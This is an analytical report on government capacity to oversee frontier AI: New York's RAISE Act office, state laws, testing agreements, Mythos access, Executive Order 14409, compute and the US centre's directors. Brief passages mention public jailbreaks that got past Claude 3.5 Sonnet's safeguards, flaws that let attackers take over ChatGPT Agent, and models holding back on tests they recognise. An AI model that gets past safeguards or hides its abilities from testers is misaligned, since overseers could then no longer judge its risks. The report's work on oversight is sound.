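New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets dates both for duties that begin automatically and for work the state must do. From 1 January 2027, companies that develop frontier models will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state also has to set up an office to receive the reports.

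Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That left the state just over nine months to prepare. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the amended law.

The office will sit inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and will report to the department's head. It can write rules to carry out the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It must also run two reporting channels. Both developers and the public will be able to report critical safety incidents through one of them, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

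According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, the office will enforce some of the duties on large developers, and the state's attorney general will enforce others. Civil penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office's main tasks do not include testing models, so it would help New York learn about problems and act on them, but not find them itself.

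Unlike Executive Order 14110, the law also provides a source of funding. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay a share of the office's running costs, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia article. This should make the office less dependent on the state's general budget. Because the charges are compulsory, a company can't stop paying if it dislikes a decision.

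Payments that are small for the companies could still matter for the office. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, or 0.1% of the revenue of a company just above the law's $500 million threshold for large developers. At the Institute for Progress's cost per specialist, $5 million would pay for about 14 people. New York's salaries may well be lower, which would let it hire more.

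### What to look for in early 2027

By November 2026 New York had opened registration for large developers, according to the news site The Paypers. That is a modest sign of activity, since a department can put a form online without having anyone to study the answers. The following would be better evidence:

| Observation | When to look | Evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A working channel for incident reports | 1 January 2027 | basic readiness |
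| A named head of the office | January to March | someone with responsibility for the work |
| Advertisements for technical staff | January to June | ability to understand the reports |
| The first bills to developers | first half of 2027 | money, and the planned size of the office |
| Proposed rules | first half of 2027 | legal staff at work |
| A demand that a company correct something | any time in 2027 | willingness to act |

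The first bills to companies may be the most useful of these indicators. The department has to estimate the office's cost before dividing it among the companies, and the ten or so large companies billed will probably object if the total looks too high. A forecaster who learns the total can also estimate the number of staff, as in the example above. The job advertisements are the next most useful, because they show whether the office is recruiting engineers or only lawyers.

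The safety frameworks that companies publish to comply with the RAISE Act would be poor evidence of New York's capacity to oversee AI. Morrison Foerster notes that California already requires identical ones, so companies would probably publish them even if the New York office had no staff.

The number of incident reports will also be hard to interpret at first. Suppose developers together average four reportable incidents a year. The office would then have about a 37% chance of receiving no reports in the first three months, even if every company obeyed the law and the reporting channel worked perfectly. A lack of reports by the end of March would therefore be little evidence of how well the office is working.

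The short reporting deadlines mean the office needs staff to read reports at any hour, and outsiders can check whether it has enough. A company that reports an imminent danger within 24 hours may do so on a Saturday night, and the report is of little use if nobody reads it until Monday. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If the office has only two or three staff by the summer, it will have to borrow people from elsewhere in the department or read some reports late.

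The office's first annual report isn't due until 2028, but forecasters can judge its capacity sooner. If by the end of June 2027 the office has no named head, has sent no invoices and has advertised no technical posts, it probably does little more than receive documents. Any one of these steps could be late for ordinary reasons, but it would be surprising if all three were.

### California and Illinois

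California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places similar duties on companies but created no dedicated AI regulator. Developers must report most critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The attorney general enforces the law. SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but it would serve researchers, not the officials who read the reports.

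By choosing an existing agency, California could start receiving reports without first building an organisation, and an emergency service is used to handling urgent calls at night. But its staff are unlikely to know whether a developer's account of a model evading its controls is complete or even plausible. The agency could fix this by hiring a few specialists or borrowing them from elsewhere, so job advertisements are a useful signal here too. From 2027 it has to publish an annual summary of the incidents. If the summary only counts them, the agency is probably just collecting reports. An explanation of what went wrong and what the developers changed would be good evidence that someone at the agency understands the incidents.

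Illinois relies more on private staff. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. If ten developers each needed an audit that took five people two months, the work would occupy about eight auditors for a full year. These auditors would not work for the state, so the law could greatly increase scrutiny of AI companies while adding little to government capacity.

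Audits could still help the state to act, but only if it employs someone who can recognise a bad audit. An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, and the developer may prefer an auditor who asks fewer questions. Before 2028, a forecaster should look for detailed standards on what an audit must cover, and for at least a few state employees who can check whether auditors have met them.

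## Testing agreements: what companies promised and what governments could test

Britain's institute and the US centre depend on developers' promises for access to unreleased models. These promises have led to tests, in one case within weeks of an agreement. But some agencies waited months for a model that others were already using, and in 2026 the White House twice interrupted access that companies were willing to give.

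### From Bletchley Park to the first tests

AI companies made their first broad promise on testing at Britain's AI summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Nine companies joined a group of governments in endorsing tests of new models before and after release. The summit statement didn't commit any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and a company that ignored it risked only embarrassment.

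In February 2024 UK AISI announced that it had begun testing unreleased models, without naming them. Two months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-deployment access, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Both could be true, since testing could begin with one developer's cooperation. But a forecaster who had expected access to all nine companies' models would have been badly wrong.

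Access then widened. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that it had given the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026, 32 months after the summit, the British minister for AI named three of the nine companies as giving access: Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. This count makes the companies' record look slightly worse than it was, because some of the nine were not building models as capable as the leaders', and the minister may not have listed every company that cooperates. But Meta and xAI were trying to compete at the frontier, and neither was on the list.

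The US centre moved faster once it had agreements. On 29 August 2024 it announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after their release. It tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model on 22 October, 54 days after the announcement, and published the results with UK AISI on 19 November. The two bodies published their report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release.

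The US centre reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the centre tried. Another laboratory could repeat this test because the challenges are public. The testers cautioned that they had limited time and resources, so both models may have been capable of more than the scores suggest.

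In 2025, testing also led to security fixes. According to OpenAI, the US centre's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave UK AISI versions of its models that did not refuse dangerous requests, along with private details of its safeguards against biological misuse.

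Britain signed a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025 under which OpenAI and the institute would exchange more technical information. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US centre review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). That brought the number of companies with such agreements to at least five.

### What each term lets a tester learn

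The table lists the known terms of three sets of promises and of the framework under President Trump's Executive Order 14409. A dash means a detail is missing.

| Term | Bletchley statement, 2023 | US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | US centre with Google, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | new frontier models | major new models | models before release | models that the NSA's director designates |
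| Number of days | – | – | – | up to 30 |
| Depth of access | – | – | – | – |
| Safeguards removed for testing | – | – | – | – |
| Who may publish | – | – | – | nondisclosure terms apply |
| Company may withdraw | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The dashes matter because two agreements that both promise "access" can let testers learn very different amounts.

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, so a tester may examine a version that the public never uses. If the final version is better at hacking, the earlier result understates the danger. A developer may also add safeguards after the test, in which case the result overstates how easily the public could misuse the model. A useful report therefore identifies the tested version and describes how it differs from the released one.

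The number of days available limits how thoroughly testers can examine a model. If they set it 200 tasks, allow ten attempts at each, and each attempt takes four hours, the attempts would take 8,000 hours one after another, or 80 hours if testers can run 100 at once. A five-day window leaves time for one round and a hurried look at the results. Thirty days would allow several rounds, which testers need because, as IFP explains, they have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out a model's highest abilities. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, or failed only because the question was flawed.

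Reading a model's reasoning requires deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. A tester who sees only final answers can't easily tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it recognised the test and held back. Knowing how the developer trained the model would also help, but UK AISI's researchers reportedly don't get that information for the top models.

Testers need access to the model both with and without its safeguards. If a protected model refuses to help design a pathogen, testers learn that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped without them. A version without refusals shows what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. Testing only that version would not show whether the safeguards work.

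How far outsiders can trust published test results depends partly on who controls publication. For example, if 30 of 100 tests find a serious problem, and companies allow all 70 reassuring reports to appear but block half of the others, the public sees 85 reports, of which only 18% describe a serious problem. The models then look safer than they are, even though every published report is accurate.

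A company that can withdraw from an agreement has some leverage even if it never does, because testers who want to see the next model have a reason to word criticism gently or send it privately. It is hard to know from outside how much this happens. The agreements have clearly not prevented all open criticism, since the 2024 report on Sonnet was blunt about its safeguards.

### Who had Claude Mythos, and when

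Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, so it could choose who examined the model first. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that more than 40 companies and organisations had received it. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not receive the model, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do.

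| Date in 2026 | Body | Access |
|---|---|---|
| April | UK AISI | tested Mythos and published findings within six days of its announcement |
| April | US centre | reportedly testing it |
| April | NSA | using it |
| 21 April | CISA | none |
| about 10 June | CISA | full access to Mythos Preview |
| by 24 June | NSA | some parts had lost access to Mythos 5 |
| early July | CISA | using Mythos to search government software for flaws |

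CISA got access about a week before 17 June, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That was about 50 days after Axios reported the gap. On 11 June, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) still described the matter as under discussion, so public reports about access can evidently be out of date on the day they appear.

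The company was probably not the only cause of the delay. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at several agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether that contributed to the delay. Meanwhile, the NSA was using Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. A judge blocked that label in March, but relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were still poor, and a forecaster who used such relations to predict access would have wrongly ranked the NSA behind CISA.

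The government then cut access itself when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos or Fable, a public version with added safeguards. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models more widely. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the restrictions also affected government users. As written, the order also required a licence for British testers to continue.

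Select organisations regained access to Mythos in late June, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026). The Washington Examiner reported that the department lifted the 18-day-old export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added more safeguards (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

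The US government could force a developer to change a frontier model, even though its testing centre had no such power. It used export law, which was written for other purposes and is poorly suited to this one. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the demand as sudden, so a long, planned evaluation probably did not prompt it. An assessment of American capacity to act based only on the centre's legal powers would have missed this use of export law.

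Access is also weak evidence of oversight when an agency is only a user. CISA's team used Mythos to search government code and had found many flaws by early July, according to Insurance Journal's sources. This work helps defend government systems, and officials who use a model every day will learn something about its abilities, but it doesn't test how dangerous the model is or whether its safeguards hold. Of the American bodies in the table, only the US centre was reportedly running that kind of test on Mythos in April.

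### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected hours before a planned signing on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have let companies share models 14 to 90 days before release.

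Section 3 of the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a classified testing process and a voluntary access framework. The process would measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the NSA's director would designate models above a set threshold as "covered". Developers could use the framework to give the government access to covered models. The section rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

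The order allows up to 30 days of access before the date when a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". Several news reports incorrectly counted from public release, which may be weeks later. The earlier date would leave more time to fix any problems the testers find, but they would see a less finished version. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers three days is still within the framework.

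The order covers cyber abilities but leaves out much else, such as help with biological weapons. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, while the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. The order doesn't mention the US centre, so forecasters should not treat it as a mandate for the centre to grow. It may do more for testing at the NSA, but outsiders will see very little of that testing.

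*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials reviewed a draft of the framework with companies on 4 August, three days after the deadline, and had no plans to publish it. Test questions should stay secret because developers could train a model on them and hackers could learn from them, but those reasons don't apply to basic terms such as the length of access or who decides. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

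The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also warns that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside is well placed to catch a mistake. It recommends using federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, as independent assessors. This would add some time to a review that may last only 30 days, but the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, so the delay seems worthwhile.

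OpenAI and Google cooperated with the government before the framework was finished. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google announced on 21 July that it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. Both dates fall before the 60 days were up, so the finished framework can't have caused the cooperation. The order may still have encouraged the companies, and seeing Anthropic lose its market for 18 days may have too.

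### The pact of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to set up internal safety controls, work with an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board review the auditors' reports.

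*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. The companies were already taking some of those steps or had already promised to, so signing required little of them.

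The accord's reviewers would be private auditors hired by the companies. A good auditor could find problems that the government lacks the staff to look for. But nothing in the reported terms gives government testers access to a model, so the accord adds to oversight capacity only if officials receive the audits and can judge them. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the US centre examine its models, was not among the six signatories. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the companies known to have agreed to the centre's tests.

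Monitoring, which the administration had still not explained in early November, has developed slowly. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The first dates came on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

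| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | a published plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | an aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The deadlines make the pact easier to judge than it was in September. By early January, outsiders should be able to count how many of the six companies have named an auditor. That count would be evidence of whether the companies keep small promises, but the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. It would be more informative to know which models an auditor may examine, and whether the task force will see an unfavourable report before the company has edited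 it.

### Fast, real and easy to interrupt

Voluntary agreements have given governments access quickly. The US centre tested its first unreleased model within 54 days of announcing an agreement, whereas the EU AI Office had to wait two years from the AI Act's entry into force before it could compel access. Developers also have reasons to cooperate, since governments can bring classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that companies lack, and companies want testers to find flaws before criminals do. OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT Agent are good evidence that such cooperation can make a product safer.

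Sceptics reply that cooperation is likely to fail when it matters most. A developer that is behind a rival, or expects a damaging result, has the strongest reason to shorten or skip the tests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was risky to put so much faith in self-policing. The uneven access after Bletchley supports this worry, since nine companies had made public promises but very few models were tested before release in the first six months.

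The record of 2026 does not fully support either view. Anthropic decided who received Mythos in April, which is the control that sceptics worry about. But the US government caused the two best-documented interruptions, in June and September. A British legal right to access might not have helped in September, because American companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments. A forecaster has to estimate both the risk that the developer will withdraw and the risk that a government with power over the developer will intervene. If each has a 15% chance of interrupting access in a given year, and they are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is about 28%.

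Both interruptions lasted less than three weeks, but if a developer gives testers a month with a model before release, an 18-day gap takes away more than half of that time. The consequences could have been worse if a dangerous model had come out during the gap.

### Telling a working agreement from a promise

A signed testing agreement is weak evidence of government access, because companies can sign whether or not they intend to share much. The first evidence that should change a forecast substantially is a statement naming the model that was tested. A statement that testers had o1 before its release is specific enough for someone to contradict, whereas "We work with governments on safety" could describe a meeting. The date of the test is also useful because it shows whether the test came early enough to affect the release.

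Google's announcement that it had provided 3.5 Flash Cyber is evidence that testers had access to the model, but not that they tested it well. A published result from the testers is stronger evidence of good testing, and a fix that follows it is stronger still.

| Agreement | Named model | Dated test | Result from the testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | none until June 2024 | before release in June 2024 | none in the first six months that named an unreleased model |
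| US centre with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | before release in October and December 2024 | published within four weeks of each release |
| US centre with Google, Microsoft and xAI, 2026 | 3.5 Flash Cyber, provided to "the government" | before 21 July 2026 | – |
| White House accord, 2026 | none | none | none |

By these standards, the August 2024 agreements were a good signal of government testing by November 2024. The May 2026 agreements are harder to judge because the US centre had stopped publishing its reports by that August. The September 2026 accord is not yet a signal of government testing.

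A year is probably a safer time to wait than six months for an agreement to produce a named, dated test. Suppose 80% of agreements that lead to regular testing produce such a test within six months, and 20% of the others do too. Starting from even odds, a forecaster who sees a test by then should raise the probability of regular testing to 80%, and one who doesn't should lower it to 20%. These percentages are guesses, and a forecaster who applied them strictly after Bletchley would have lowered the probability for UK AISI to 20% in May 2024, a month before Anthropic named Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a model the institute had tested.

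A company can also use a single test for publicity, so a useful indicator is the share of its major releases that government testers saw in advance. UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, but that total doesn't show which important models it missed. If a company releases four major models in a year and names a government tester for only one, the other three deserve as much attention as the one it publicized. The next major releases from Google, Microsoft and xAI will give forecasters their first chance to calculate this share for the May 2026 agreements.

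## Computing power: allocations announced and delivered

Testers need computing power to run a model thousands of times once its developer gives them access. In November 2023 Britain promised its new institute priority access to two supercomputers. The machines did not open fully until July 2025, 17 months after the institute announced that it was testing unreleased models. Promises of public computing power may therefore be a poor guide to when testing will begin.

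### What testers run, and on whose machines

A testing body needs computing power mainly for inference, which means running an already trained model. Some research also involves training, for example to find out whether an attacker could remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

Tests of a closed model usually run on the developer's servers, because companies rarely hand over the model. A public supercomputer can't replace those servers, so testers depend on how much use the developer allows or how much they can afford to buy. To test an open-weight model, which anyone can download, testers need chips of their own, which a public supercomputer can provide.

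A country's total computing power is a poor guide to how much of it a tester can use, because many other people use the same machines. Britain's two machines form the AI Research Resource, which more than 350 projects had used by January 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament.

Totals are also hard to compare because a machine's speed depends on the precision of its calculations. Isambard-AI, the larger British machine, can make about 0.25 quintillion calculations a second at the high precision that climate scientists need, or 21 quintillion at the lower precision that suits AI. A press release that quotes the second figure makes the same machine look about 84 times as powerful.

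### Isambard-AI

The government announced Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, in September 2023. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, it tripled funding for the AI Research Resource to £300 million and added Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge. Its announcement, *Technology Secretary announces investment boost making British AI supercomputing 30 times more*, promised researchers access to the machines from summer 2024, with priority for the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the institute the next day, and its founding paper repeated the promise.

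*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the team put a prefabricated data centre in a car park and switched on the first 168 chips on 26 March 2024, about five months after signing the contract. Those were 3% of the planned 5,448, and the team expected to have the rest in production by the end of the year.

The full machine took longer. In July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction, and early users of Dawn had about 400 of its 1,024 chips, according to another answer in Parallel Parliament. The AI Research Resource opened with all its chips in July 2025, about 20 months after the summit promise and a year later than planned. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) notes that some researchers had already been using many of the chips for six months.

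The institute announced its first tests of unreleased models seven weeks before Bristol switched on those 168 chips, so it must have used other computers, probably a mixture of commercial cloud services and the developers' servers. The Frontier AI Taskforce had wanted Isambard-AI for "more compute intensive safety research", which suggests it did not expect to need the machine for its first evaluations.

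In the scoring table, the 2023 promise counts as a correct signal because capacity grew after it, but the machine arrived too late to have caused the early growth. The promise may have been useful only as a sign that ministers were serious, and forecasters already had the £100 million and the summit as evidence of that.

### What the institute itself received

None of these documents gives the date the institute first used Isambard-AI or the number of chip-hours it received (a chip-hour, or GPU-hour, is one AI chip running for one hour). An April 2024 slide from STFC (2024), a public research funder, lists the institute separately among the bodies with a share of the machine. The 2025 roadmap guarantees the institute a "dedicated track" and lets it decide how to use its capacity. Neither document gives a figure for the institute's share.

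The government is much more precise about other users. Researchers can apply for between 10,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, depending on the scheme, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Start-ups backed by the state's Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million GPU-hours each, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

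These users may compete with the institute for computing time. If all 5,448 chips ran continuously, Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million chip-hours a year. In three months, start-ups asked for more than 67 million, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), which announced that Sovereign AI was doubling their allocation. The machine had the same number of chips in April 2026 as at its launch, so a larger share for start-ups leaves less for everyone else unless some chips were idle.

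A dedicated track should protect the institute from that competition, but outsiders can't check how well it does. When the government decided in July 2026 to disband the department that had guaranteed the track, a member of the House of Lords asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum, Computer Weekly reported.

### The Edinburgh machine

In October 2023 the government also announced an £800 million exascale supercomputer for the University of Edinburgh, due to start running in 2025. Exascale means at least one quintillion precise calculations a second, about four times what Isambard-AI can do. The technology ministry said the machine's uses would include AI safety research, according to MLex's *AI safety research a focus of planned UK supercomputer*. In November the chancellor promised a further £500 million to expand the AI Research Resource (UKRI's *AI Research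 Resource funding opportunity launches*).

A new government cancelled both commitments on 2 August 2024. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the exascale supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The ministry said that the previous government had promised the money without ever budgeting for it, which Conservatives dispute (Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025)). Of the £1.6 billion promised the previous autumn for these projects and the AI Research Resource, 81% was withdrawn within ten months.

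The government revived the plan in June 2025 with up to £750 million. EPCC's *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025) describes a machine for scientists across the UK. Under the roadmap, it is due to start operating in 2027, two years after the original date. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes a separate £750 million machine, announced in June 2026 and due in 2030.

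The original promise was a false positive for any forecast that ended before 2027. The institute's technical team more than tripled between May 2024 and June 2026, so the cancellation was also misleading if taken as a sign that Britain was losing interest in testing AI.

The AI Security Institute's website still advertises priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing in the AI Research Resource and the exascale programme. That is close to the £1.6 billion promised in 2023, so the figure probably dates from before the cancellation. The page lists the director who arrived in August 2026 but gives annual funding as £66 million, the sum for the previous financial year, so the institute evidently updates names more often than figures. The government has since promised over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource, as well as the new money for Edinburgh. These promises could make the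 claim roughly true again, but most of that computing is not yet available.

### The American schemes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students free access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). The fiscal 2026 funding bill provided $30 million for it (MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*), three times the maximum the bill allowed for the US centre.

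Counting that $30 million towards American oversight would overstate it, because the money is for other people. The public descriptions of NAIRR do not list the US centre as an entitled user. Its staff might be able to apply as researchers, but they would have to wait for a decision, and testing OpenAI's models with computing that OpenAI had helped to provide would be awkward. NAIRR could still help indirectly if academics use it to develop tests that the centre later adopts.

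NAIRR has secured money to operate, but reports differ on how much. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) reported in September that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years on an operations centre. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) gives the eventual award as $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. Either NSF scaled down the plan or Tech Brew mistook the total for an annual sum.

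CalCompute, the public computing cluster planned in California's SB 53, is at a much earlier stage. So far, the law has only created a consortium of 14 members to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The report must recommend who may use the cluster and how to pay for it. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, reserves seats for academics, labour representatives and technical experts, among others, but none for the emergency services office that receives incident reports or the attorney general who enforces the law.

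The whole section takes effect only when the legislature funds it. As of May 2026 the legislature had provided no money, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, and without money the state cannot form the consortium. In August the state's official register still showed no report (State of California, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*). A private group has asked for donations to write one itself (Manifund, *CalCompute framework report research funding*). The January deadline therefore depends on funding, and a forecaster who saw only the date would probably expect too much.

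| Scheme | Is an oversight body an entitled user? | Operating money | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI and Dawn | yes, UK AISI, with no published amount | yes, for five to six years at Isambard-AI | fully since July 2025 |
| Edinburgh | in the original plan, according to UK AISI | withdrawn in 2024, new funding promised in 2025 | planned for 2027 |
| NAIRR | not named as one | yes | since January 2024 |
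| CalCompute | undecided | none by May 2026 | no |

### Whether computing power is the scarce input

IFP's costing of the US centre includes a computing allowance of 8% of staff costs and overheads, or just under 7% of the total. In the $84 million budget for an equipped centre, that is about $5.7 million a year.

Isambard-AI gives a rough idea of what this would buy. McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors put its full cost, including electricity and support staff, at over £300 million for five to six years. That is roughly £1.15, or $1.50, per chip-hour if the machine runs continuously. At that price, $5.7 million buys nearly 4 million chip-hours, or about 8% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. A commercial provider might charge twice as much, which would halve the number of chip-hours.

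On these figures, computing power is not the scarce input. Doubling computing power would add 7% to the centre's budget, while doubling staff and overheads would add 85%. A testing body with money can also rent chips within days, whereas NIST expects to take three months on average to fill a new post.

The British timeline is better evidence than IFP's fixed percentage, which can't show that computing is cheap. The institute had a technical team of more than 30 and published results by May 2024, over a year before its promised machines fully opened. Throughout that period, it had fewer people than it wanted.

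### The case that agents will change this

Most of that evidence dates from when tests were short. A model needs a few seconds of computing to answer a question, but an agent may work on a task for a day or more. Testers also have to rerun the tasks for each new set-up they try.

Suppose testers run an agent ten times on each of 100 day-long tasks, and repeat everything with five set-ups. That is 5,000 attempts and 120,000 hours of running time. At an assumed $10 an hour, testing one model would cost $1.2 million. Testing twelve models a year, to match the number of reports NIST hopes to publish from 2029, would cost $14.4 million, two and a half times IFP's allowance. If each attempt used a team of ten agents, the cost would rise to $144 million, more than the equipped centre's whole budget.

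Testers could save money by stopping failing attempts early and repeating only the most informative tasks, though they might miss what a model can do only after many tries. Developers could also let them use closed models for free. That would solve the budget problem but give a company another way to limit a test, by capping the number of runs without formally refusing access.

The objection seems right about the most thorough tests of agents, and a costing from 2026 could be far too low by 2028. But these tests also need more people. If a specialist spent half an hour on the record of each attempt, reviewing twelve models would take 30,000 hours a year, the work of about 18 people. AI tools could do some of the reading, but someone would have to check the results, particularly when the model under test might be hiding what it can do.

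### When an allocation is informative

An allocation is most useful to a forecaster when the government reserves it for the testing body, states it in chip-hours and provides staff to use it. For example, 5% of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep 272 chips running constantly. A forecaster could compare that figure with the chip-hours needed for a planned set of tests, but couldn't make that comparison from a phrase such as "priority access".

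The terms should also show whether testers can use many chips at once. If a developer gives them a model for five days, 272 chips supply only about 33,000 chip-hours. Half of Isambard-AI would supply ten times as much, so the right to take over that half for five days might be more useful than a larger allocation spread evenly over the year.

Staffing is the condition that Britain's current plans are least likely to meet. The government intends to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 while holding the institute's budget at £60 million a year. With the same share of the machines, the institute would have twenty times as much computing power but little money for more people to design tests and study the results. Until the institute advertises posts to go with the new chips, forecasters can expect the expansion to help its research more than its capacity to test new models.

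## Directors of the US centre: backgrounds, tenure and independence

The US centre has had three directors since February 2024. None stayed longer than a year, and one served for only four days. Their careers, which forecasters could assess on the day of each appointment, were a poor guide to what the centre did next.

### Who has led the centre

| Director | Previous career | In charge | How it ended |
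|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | economic adviser to President Biden | February 2024 to February 2025 | left 16 days after President Trump took office |
| Collin Burns | researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | four days in April 2026 | removed, reportedly over ties to Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | head of the Energy Department's Office of Science | April to July 2026 | resigned without a public reason |
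| Arvind Raman (acting) | dean of engineering at Purdue University | since July 2026 | still acting in November 2026 |

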